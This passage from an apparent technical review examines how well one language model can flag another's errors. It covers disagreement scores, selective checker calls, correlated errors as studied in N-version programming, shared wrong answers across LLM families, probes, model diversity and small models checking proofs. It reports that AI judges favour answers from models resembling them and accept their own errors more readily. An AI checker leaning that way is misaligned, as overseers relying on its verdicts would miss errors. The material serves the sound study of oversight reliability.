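Hamidieh and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how much the models' successes overlapped on each task. They defined the overlap between two models as the number of questions both got right divided by the number at least one got right. The epistemic score detected errors better on tasks with more overlap, with a correlation of 0.72. When models succeed on different questions, a right answer often meets disagreement from models that got it wrong, so disagreement is a less reliable sign of error. The correlation covers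 only about ten tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

Summarisation is an exception because a news story has many acceptable summaries. Two models can each consistently produce a different good summary, which gives a high epistemic score even though neither has made an error. Subtracting the primary model's own variation helps only if that model also varies between acceptable answers. Ambiguous questions cause the same problem.

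On XSum, the judge accepted 48% of Qwen's summaries but no more than about 20% of any other model's. Qwen's epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.31, which means its good summaries usually received higher uncertainty scores than its bad ones. Disagreement with much weaker summarisers was, if anything, a sign that Qwen's summary was good. On average, total uncertainty still performed better than self-inconsistency, but not for Qwen or Llama.

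TruthfulQA was the hardest task. Hamidieh and colleagues point to the variety of valid answers. Another possible reason is that the questions target popular misconceptions, which several models may have learned from similar text.

Paraphrasing affects this method less than it affects perplexity, because the method compares meanings, but the choice of similarity measure still matters. When the researchers replaced the embeddings with a model that estimates whether one answer implies the other, the average AUROC of total uncertainty on TriviaQA rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while that of self-inconsistency stayed at about 0.77. This is probably because the same answer varies more in phrasing between models than between samples from one model.

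When part of an output has a single right value, comparing only that part avoids much of the difficulty of comparing whole outputs. Correct solutions to a math problem can be worded very differently and still end in the same number, though summaries have no equivalent of that number. On GSM8K, Hamidieh and colleagues compared whole solutions and got an AUROC of 0.65, while Gorbett and Jana compared only the final numbers and got 0.90. The two experiments used different models, so the gap is only a rough measure of the benefit.

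### Calling the checker only when in doubt

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tried to save money by running the checker on only some questions. To find out how much self-consistency could still be improved, they first trained a neural network on labelled examples to make the best use it could of the similarities among a model's own answers. The best existing formulas performed almost as well, so better formulas would gain little. Adding a second model's answers raised the best achievable performance, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

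Their method has two stages. The primary model answers the question ten times, and software calculates a self-inconsistency score. The system accepts the answer if the score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. If the score is between the thresholds, the checker also answers ten times, and the system flags the case if the two models' answers differ too much on average. Xue and colleagues set the thresholds using 400 labelled questions and tested 20 pairs of models on three question-answering datasets.

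Calling the checker selectively saved a modest amount of computation. With Llama-3-70B as the checker, running it on every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. To keep 95% of that gain, the system had to call the checker on 72% to 86.5% of questions. Calling it on 40% to 49% kept 70% of the gain. If the checker is ten times the size of the primary model, even calling it on 40% to 49% of questions adds roughly four to five times the computation of the self-consistency check.

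Hamidieh and colleagues object that the method accepts a model's consistent answers without checking them against a second model, even though confident errors are found among those answers. An example from Xue and colleagues shows the risk. They asked Llama-3-70B who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. Mixtral, the checker, named Chris Rea all ten times. Llama's self-inconsistency score was only 0.18, while the score for differences between the two models was 0.92. If Llama had named Brooks all ten times, its self-inconsistency score would have been close to zero, and the system would probably have accepted the answer without consulting Mixtral.

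A system built to catch confident errors would instead flag inconsistent answers immediately and call the checker on the consistent ones. This would save little money if the model is usually consistent. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement with itself on 77% of the science questions, so the checker would still have to run on about three quarters of them.

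## Errors that two models share

Comparing two models' answers can't reveal the errors they share. The number of shared errors depends on how often each model is wrong and how much their errors overlap.

### How much can overlap

The simplest case is a set of false claims that two models each judge to be true or false. Gorbett and colleagues apply a standard formula to it. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is

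p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent models would have by chance. The second is the extra overlap that comes from failing on the same claims. The total can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because two models can't share more errors than the better one makes.

Suppose model A accepts 10% of the false claims and model B accepts 5%. The table shows how the overlap affects recall, with each model in turn as the primary one:

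| Error correlation | Both accept | Recall if A is the primary model | Recall if B is the primary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 88% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 75% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 62% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% | 0% |

Each model's error rate is the same in every row, so benchmark scores alone can't show whether the checker would catch nearly all of B's errors or none of them.

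When a question has more than two possible answers, the formula gives the share of inputs on which both models are wrong, but they give the same wrong answer on only some of those inputs. For example, the two image networks in Arguing Machines had an error correlation of about 0.66, but disagreement still flagged nearly half of the inputs that both got wrong.

### Why separate programs fail together

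Engineers faced this problem in ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system compares the programs' outputs. Some of these systems worked much like a disagreement flag. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. On Swedish railways, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Such designs rely on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

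In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

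The programs were very reliable. They failed on an average of 0.07% of the tests, and six never failed at all. With those failure rates, independent programs would have failed together, two or more at a time, on about 126 tests. They actually did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of the tests eight programs failed at once. (A failure meant that any of 241 true-or-false results was wrong, so programs that failed together didn't always make the same mistake. A comparison of all their results would have caught some of these cases.)

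The students hadn't copied from each other, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one way that three points can lie on a straight line. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and rounding, since the specification was clear on these points. Experience gave little protection, since the most experienced real-time programmer's code shared several faults with other programs.

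The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also stress that using several versions may still help, though less than it would if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that supports this.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such failures could arise without any contact between programmers. In their model, each input has a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs chosen separately both fail on an input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

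chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

If two programs each fail half the time on a tenth of inputs and never on the rest, each fails on 5% of inputs overall. Both would fail on 0.25% of inputs if their failures were independent, but the variance in difficulty across inputs adds 2.25 percentage points, so both fail on 2.5%. When one program fails, the input must belong to the difficult tenth, so the other program's chance of failing rises from 5% to 50%. The error correlation is 0.47, even though neither program influences the other. It would be zero only if every input were equally difficult.

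Adding more programs also helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a majority vote among five programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program. With independent failures, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to get that input wrong.

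Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written with deliberately different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative. If one method fails half the time on one tenth of inputs and the other fails half the time on a different tenth, each fails on 5% of inputs but they never fail together. In theory, then, programs written with different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. For AI models, the practical question is whether different companies' training methods differ enough to have this effect.

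### How often language models share a wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and four options per question, the average was 60%, compared with about 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

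The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true, so part of the overlap comes from the questions. A reviewer misses a shared error whatever its cause. Gorbett and colleagues express the same results as a share of all questions. An average pair of models gave the same wrong answer to 9.2% of the questions on HELM and 17.7% of those on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

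Kim and colleagues then looked for features of a pair of models that predicted more agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Their equation predicts that two HELM models of average accuracy give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so on about 74%. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

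Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a different measure. Raw agreement is a poor way to compare models, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

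To get the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, then average over all questions. The chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right and put all their probability on one option every time. They would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of the questions by chance. If they agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Two models with 95% accuracy would agree on 90.3% of questions by chance, so if they agreed on 90%, their CAPA would be about zero. A CAPA of 1 means that the models always give the same answer with full confidence.

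Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading language models became more similar by this measure as the models became more capable. This is a problem for using one strong model to check another, because the checker makes fewer mistakes but repeats a larger share of the primary model's mistakes. But faulty answer keys may explain some of the trend. As models improve, questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", and good models should agree on those questions.

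Similarity also distorts the results when the checker judges the primary model's answer. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

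Forecasting gives a higher but less informative figure. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it barely changed when Spiro excluded questions whose outcomes the models may have seen in training.

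Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Both models' errors therefore include the same outcome, which raises their correlation even if the forecasts are unrelated. If half the questions resolve "yes" and two forecasters pick random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, unrelated to each other or to the questions, their errors will have a correlation of 0.86. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness than the correlation.

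### Adding more checkers

Adding more checkers may not catch the errors that one checker shares with the primary model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems wrong (5.2%), while a statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The true rate is uncertain because the test had so few problems, and a few faulty answer keys would change the measured rate considerably. Disagreement could still flag some of the 17 for review, because the models may have given different wrong answers.

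Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together. An example with three models and four equally large groups of questions shows why:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern: wrong models | A | B | C | A, B and C | 25% |
| Second pattern: wrong models | A and B | A and C | B and C | None | Never |

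In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first pattern and on none in the second. Anyone planning to use several checkers therefore has to measure how often all of them are wrong on the same question.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

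9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would equal only about 2.6 independent votes. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Kohli's figures also show how well disagreement would work as a flag. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. On the other 681, the majority was wrong about 251 times. Flagging every item with at least one dissenting vote would therefore catch 90% of the majority's errors, but people would have to review 68% of the items. The majority would be wrong on 37% of the items they reviewed, a modest improvement on the 28% expected from random review.

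Shared errors are still far more common than they would be if the models erred independently. When all the models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Ambiguity may account for some of this, because the answer counted as right was sometimes only the most popular of several reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

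### A lower limit without labels

All these measurements require an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without one, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. For example, one claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both has made an error, which we can tell without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

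The researchers call the rate at which both models accept both claims in a pair the consistency floor. It is a lower limit on the share of false claims that both models accept. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. If both models also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the floor is 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

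In the other four pairs, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so it didn't contradict itself. If both models do this, their answers look the same as those of two models that agree on the truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" wouldn't change the recorded answers, so no analysis of them can reveal the error without more information. Without labels, every claim that both models accept could be false, so the upper limit on the rate at which both accept a false claim is the rate at which both accept any claim, which is not a useful limit.

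Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The full study covered 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset, drawn from five datasets. Four of the datasets could supply contradictory pairs: simple factual statements, yes-or-no questions about a passage, inferences from one sentence to another, and film reviews.

For the models' ordinary answers, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, but much of that came from a tendency to answer "yes" to almost anything, which produces many contradictions. With that bias removed, the range was 30% to 78%. On the three datasets other than the simple facts, 8% to 37% of the answers that both models in a typical pair accepted were still wrong, while the floor could prove errors in only 2% to 11%.

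A low floor is not good evidence that two models share few errors, because training a model to be consistent removes the contradictions but not necessarily the errors. The floor can fall to almost nothing while the shared errors remain. The floor also depends on well-formed pairs. If both claims in a pair are true and both models judge them correctly, the pair is wrongly counted as a shared error.

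### Reading activations instead of answers

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether models share fewer errors internally than in their answers. Two models might give the same wrong answer while their internal activations differ. The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a claim is true. They then compared pairs of probes with pairs of ordinary answers, adjusting the thresholds so that the answers accepted as many claims as the probes did:

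| Share of false claims | Ordinary answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept, expected by chance | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap from correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Both accept, total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

The probes shared fewer errors than the ordinary answers, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the ordinary answers. The higher accuracy isn't surprising, since the probes had learned from labelled examples and the models answered without any.

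Disagreement between two probes exposed only 39% or 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. The other probe made the rest of those errors too.

Some shared errors can be detected even when two probes agree. A classifier trained to pick out false claims among those the probes agreed on had an AUROC of 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.64 on new ones. It worked just as well with one model's activations as with both. A simpler method, which needs no further labels, is to rank the agreed claims for review by how unsure the less confident probe is. This gave an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the probe. In one test, people reviewing the least certain 10% of agreed claims would have found errors in 23% of them, compared with 10% under random review.

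### Does a different kind of model help?

Many people choose a checker from a different company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that this helps less than the error correlations suggest:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept a false claim, first type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
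| Error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept a false claim, second type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The correlation fell with both types of probe, but the shared errors fell by about one percentage point with one type and rose slightly with the other. This is because, in the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors and the rest depends on how accurate the two models are, so a less accurate checker can easily cancel out the benefit of a lower correlation. Some of the models from other families were less accurate, and when the researchers left those families out, the second type of probe gave 8.4% in both columns.

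In other studies, too, family made a fairly small difference. Kohli's same-family pairs had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 15 recent models, Chen reports correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 within and 0.38 between on a harder test.

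The case for diversity is stronger in image recognition. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image models, with ResNet-50 as the reference. They mostly used models with between 74% and 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that differences in accuracy wouldn't affect the results. They counted how often exactly one model in a pair was right. This happened least when the models differed only in their random starting weights, and increasingly often when they differed in training settings, design, training objective and training data, in that order.

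The differences were large enough that combining models improved accuracy. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images and ALIGN, which had learned from images and captions collected from the web, was right on 75.5%. Averaging their predictions gave 83.4%. Such gains come from models being good at different things. In another pair, CLIP, which also learned from captioned web images, was better at man-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better at nature. Adding only weaker models, none above 77.4% accuracy, to a model with 82.9% raised the combined accuracy to as much as 86.7%.

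Greater diversity between the two models improves recall because they disagree on some cases that both would otherwise get wrong. But it also produces false alarms, where the checker is wrong and the model being checked is right. These make up half of the cases where only one model is right if the two are equally accurate, and more than half if the checker is less accurate.

These results are consistent with the findings about language models, because models from different companies can have similar training. ResNet-50 learned from labelled photographs and ALIGN from captioned web images. Language models from different companies learn largely from the same public text, often with similar methods. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the image models had different methods, so different inputs were hard for them. The same inputs may be hard for two language models even if different companies made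 them.

Differences between two models' outputs are weak evidence that the models were trained differently or make different errors. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that research on AI-written programs has measured how differently the programs are written, but not whether they fail on different inputs. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines and still shared faults.

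Using a different model is still better than asking the primary model to check itself. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models judge their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. After the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, every model's odds of accepting an error were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. Comparing the two attempts would therefore miss about four fifths of the errors.

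When models are equally accurate, there is good reason to prefer a diverse set. Chen found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality, and Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learns more from a weaker one's labels when the two are less alike. But the variation between individual pairs is much larger than the average effect of model family. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, the share of false claims that both probes accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

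The safest way to choose a checker is therefore to test several on labelled examples of the actual task and count the errors each one shares with the primary model. This takes more labels than measuring accuracy, because recall is the share of the primary model's errors that a checker exposes, so only the examples the primary model gets wrong count towards it. If the primary model is wrong 10% of the time, 500 labelled examples contain about 50 errors. A checker that exposed half of them would have a recall of 50%, give or take 14 percentage points. A test of this size could rule out a very poor checker but could not reliably separate two similar ones.

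## What a difference in capability does to the signal

A developer has to check its most capable model with one that is weaker or, at best, about equal. A weaker checker makes more mistakes of its own, which cause false alarms. It also tends to fail on the same hard questions as the primary model, so it misses errors. For yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic shows how large the capability gap can be before disagreement stops being a useful signal.

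### Precision and recall on yes-or-no questions

When a question has only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree. Let s be the share of items the primary model gets wrong, w the share the checker gets wrong, and b the share both get wrong. The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on s + w − 2b of the items. The primary model is the wrong one on s − b of them, so

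precision = (s − b) / (s + w − 2b)

recall = 1 − b/s

Suppose the primary model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. The table shows how three checkers would do, with and without an error correlation of 0.25. The last column shows how many errors reviewers would find by reading the same number of items at random.

| Checker's errors | Error correlation | Items flagged | Errors found | Precision | Recall | Found by random review |
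|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 68 | 49 | 72% | 98% | 3 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 53 | 41 | 78% | 83% | 3 |
| 60 | 0 | 104 | 47 | 45% | 94% | 5 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 78 | 34 | 44% | 68% | 4 |
| 300 | 0 | 320 | 35 | 11% | 70% | 16 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 270 | 10 | 3.7% | 20% | 14 |

A checker that is only slightly weaker, with 60 errors, is still very useful. Because of the correlation, it misses about a quarter of the errors it would otherwise find, but nearly half of its flags are still correct. A checker with 300 errors and the same correlation is worse than random review. Reviewers would read more than a quarter of all the answers and find 10 errors, a precision of 3.7%, compared with 5% for random review. The other 40 errors are among the 730 answers on which the models agree, so reviewers would do better to read those.

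Precision is above 50% only if the checker is more accurate than the primary model. One model is wrong in every disagreement, and it is usually the one that makes more mistakes. With a weaker checker, precision can't exceed s/(s + w), even if the two models never fail together. For 50 and 300 errors that limit is 14%. (The checker with 20 errors does best, but anyone who can run it on every question could simply use its answers.)

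### When a flag beats random review

A flag is better than random review if its precision is higher than the primary model's error rate. This is the same as requiring the checker to disagree more often when the primary model is wrong than when it is right:

(s − b)/s > (w − b)/(1 − s)

In the last row of the table, the checker disagrees with 20% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones, so it fails this test. If both models are right more than half the time, the condition can also be written as a limit on the error correlation r:

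r < [(1 − 2w)/√(w(1 − w))] / [(1 − 2s)/√(s(1 − s))]

Reviewing cases where the two models disagree beats random review only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain limit. If the checker is at least as accurate as the primary model, the limit is 1 or more, so disagreement beats random review unless the two models make exactly the same errors. If their errors are independent, it does so with any checker that is right more than half the time. For a primary model that is wrong 5% of the time, the limit is 0.65 for a checker with a 10% error rate, 0.36 at 20%, 0.21 at 30% and 0.10 at 40%.

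These limits are a problem because the average error correlations that Kohli and Chen measured between language models ranged from 0.38 to 0.53. Those averages may not apply to very unequal pairs, because two models with 50 and 300 errors can share at most 50, which caps their correlation at 0.35. But even a correlation of 0.21 would make that checker useless.

### More possible answers

Weak checkers do better on questions with many possible answers, because two models that are both wrong can still disagree. Let s and w be the number of questions the stronger and weaker models get wrong, and b the number they both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on a share q of those b questions, flagging disagreements catches s − qb of the stronger model's errors and sends s + w − (1 + q)b questions to reviewers.

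For the worst checker in the table, both models fail on 40 questions. Kim and colleagues measured an average q of 60% on one set of four-option questions. At that value, the checker would flag 286 questions and find 26 errors instead of 10. If the models never gave the same wrong answer, it would flag 310 questions and find all 50 errors.

That is a large improvement in recall, but precision only rises to 9% in the first case and 16% in the second. The checker still raises false alarms on the 260 questions that it gets wrong and the primary model gets right, and adding answer options doesn't reduce that number.

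### Stronger checkers

Cross-model perplexity measures how improbable the primary model's answer is according to the checker. Gorbett and Jana tested whether it becomes a better signal as the checker's capability advantage over the primary model grows. On MMLU they found no link between the capability gap and AUROC (a correlation of 0.12). On TriviaQA the correlation was 0.63 with a passage, and their results for individual pairs give about 0.61 without one. On GSM8K it was −0.22, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that on multiple-choice questions, differences in training matter more than the gap, while open-ended factual questions need a checker with knowledge the primary model lacks.

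The accuracy gap may be the wrong thing to measure, though, because it can be large either when the checker is good or when the primary model is very poor. On MMLU, Gemma-270M was right 24% of the time and its checker, Llama-1B, was right 43% of the time. Despite this 19-point gap, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.56. When Llama-3-8B checked OLMo-7B, the gap was 5 points and the AUROC was 0.82.

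The pattern is clearer when the results are grouped by checker. The next table uses the simpler method, which compares the two models' answers, and shows each checker's average AUROC across the primary models it was paired with. It includes only pairs in which the checker's accuracy was more than 5 points higher than the primary model's.

| Checker | Accuracy on MMLU | AUROC on MMLU | Accuracy on GSM8K | AUROC on GSM8K |
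|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 72% | 0.81 | 90% | 0.96 |
| OLMo-7B | 56% | no pairs | 84% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 0.75 | 61% | 0.86 |
| Llama-1B | 43% | 0.61 | 37% | 0.84 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 42% | 0.61 | 24% | 0.74 |

More accurate checkers gave better signals on both tests. The checkers were paired with different primary models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the formulas predict the same result because the checker's own errors cause false alarms.

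Gorbett and Jana did not test a weaker checker, but in five of their pairs the checker was at most 5 points more accurate than the primary model. In all five, the primary model's own entropy was a better signal than cross-model perplexity. On MMLU, for example, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B were equally accurate, and Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for OLMo's perplexity. On TriviaQA with a passage, perplexity's advantage over entropy also grew with the checker's lead in accuracy. A weaker checker would presumably do worse, at least with this method.

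### A primary model that outgrows its checkers

Hamidieh and colleagues tested weaker checkers on TriviaQA by keeping four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as checkers and making the primary model larger, up to Qwen2.5-32B. As the primary model grew, AUROC tended to fall both for self-inconsistency and for total uncertainty, the score that compares the primary model's answers with the checkers' answers, so the errors of larger models were harder to find with either method. But total uncertainty had the higher AUROC at every size, including where the primary model was much stronger than any of its checkers.

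In the reverse experiment, Mistral-7B remained the primary model while the size of a single checker varied. Total uncertainty beat self-inconsistency even when the checker was less than half Mistral's size, though larger checkers helped more on TriviaQA. This is good evidence that a weaker model can add information, at least when its disagreement is combined with the primary model's inconsistency.

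Disagreement alone is less reliable. The epistemic score measures how far a model's answers differ from the others' after subtracting its own variation. These are some of the results for individual models:

| Primary model and task | Its accuracy | Average accuracy of the other four | AUROC of epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on NQ-open (factual questions) | 37% | 53% | 0.70 |
| Qwen on TriviaQA | 50% | 61% | 0.67 |
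| Qwen on AmbigQA (some ambiguous questions) | 42% | 55% | 0.64 |
| Llama on GSM8K | 69% | 49% | 0.35 |
| Qwen on XSum (summaries) | 48% | 17% | 0.31 |

Qwen was the least accurate of the five models on the first three tasks and had the best epistemic score on all three. Llama was the most accurate model on GSM8K and had the worst score, a result like Qwen's on XSum. Llama's right answers tended to attract more disagreement than its wrong ones, as with the checker that made 300 errors.

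Adding disagreement to self-inconsistency made the signal worse in both cases. The AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 for Llama on GSM8K and from 0.82 to 0.81 for Qwen on XSum.

The pattern has exceptions. Qwen was also the most accurate model on HotpotQA, about 10 points ahead of the others' average, but its epistemic score still had an AUROC of 0.68. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, but anyone whose primary model is much stronger than its checkers should still test disagreement on labelled examples before relying on it.

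### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

A checker can also read the primary model's solution and judge whether it is correct. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Variation in Verification* with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and judged solutions from all 15 models, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

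Wrong solutions from stronger models were much harder to catch. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. In the example of 1,000 answers with 50 errors, a recall of 17% would catch eight or nine of the errors. The two Qwen models may make some of the same mistakes, but nearly all the judges generally caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions when stronger models wrote them.

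Zhou and colleagues measured recall only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, which largely ruled out the explanation that strong models simply fail on harder problems. They found that weak models made more surface-level errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

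Harder problems mainly increased the number of false alarms. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of the false alarms contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. A judge that works this way has much the same weakness as a checker that answers the question independently.

Better problem solvers were generally better judges, but the benefit depended on difficulty. It was steady on medium-difficulty problems. On hard maths problems, the average of the judges' accuracy on right and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65%, and on hard reasoning problems judges did worse than guessing. GPT-4o also lost most of its advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when judging the strongest models, because both missed most of the errors.

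A slightly weaker primary model may sometimes be a better choice when another model checks its solutions. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it marked as wrong, the gap was 2.5 points. The smaller model made more mistakes, but they were easier for GPT-4o to catch.

### Small models checking proofs

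Later work is more encouraging about weak checkers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), six models judged AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems, which human experts had already graded. Two were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 series.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That difference is smaller than one might expect given how much better the large models are at solving such problems. Nearly all of it came from flawed proofs, which the small models accepted 13.3 percentage points more often than the large models did. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only about 1 point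 on average.

The small models typically missed errors in two ways. Sometimes a model repeated a proof's faulty reasoning and approved the proof. Other times it supplied a missing argument and then judged the proof as if the argument had been there.

Naik and colleagues suspected that the small models could find these errors if prompted differently. They used a coding agent to search for better prompts, testing them on 140 flawed proofs with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, and the search produced 12. One tells the model to look for unjustified claims, another to look for counterexamples to each lemma, and another to try to repair the proof and reject it if it needs repairs. The repair prompt makes use of the models' tendency to fill in missing arguments.

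With at least one of the 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the actual error in all but 3 of the 140 proofs. (The paper's introduction gives the number missed as 5.) With the strictest single prompt, it found the error in 108. With the same prompts, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B identified errors in 137 proofs and Qwen3.5-35B in 90, and about 85% of what each found matched the known error.

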